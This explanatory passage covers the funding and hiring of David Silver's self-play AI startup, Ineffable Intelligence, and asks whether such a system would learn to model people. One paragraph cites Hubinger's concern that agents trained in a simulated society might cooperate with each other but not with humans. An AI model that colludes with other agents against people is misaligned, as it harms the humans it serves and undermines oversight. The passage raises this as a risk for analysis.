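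In February 2026, The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round* reported that Sequoia was leading a seed round of about $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, puts the final amount, raised in April, at $1.1 billion. The round valued the company at $5 billion and was the largest seed round ever in Europe. The company chose Google Cloud to provide its computing, on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*).

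By September it had also hired six people with the title of cofounder. Three of them had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first learned to imitate human games and then improved by playing against versions of itself, so it is closer to the original AlphaGo than to AlphaZero.

None of these reports, the latest from September 2026, describes a research result. So far, the company is evidence that investors find the idea credible, but not that the success of self-play extends to useful work in general.

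Whether its system would model people depends partly on what is in the training environment, which Sequoia calls "a world built to teach it". If that world contained only objects obeying physical laws, an agent could learn a great deal without learning about minds. If it contained other agents, the system would do better by predicting them, as the programs for Diplomacy and Overcooked did, but those agents need not resemble people. Hubinger discusses a different proposal, in which agents learn to cooperate in a simulated society. He worries that they might cooperate with each other but not with us, much as people might not cooperate with aliens. If the designers added simulated people to prevent this, the system would have a reason to model humans before it interacted with real ones.

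Training an AI without human data would not keep it from forming models of humans, because "all knowledge" presumably includes psychology and economics. An agent that discovered those subjects for itself would understand people without having imitated them, and once it began working for people, it would also learn from their reactions.
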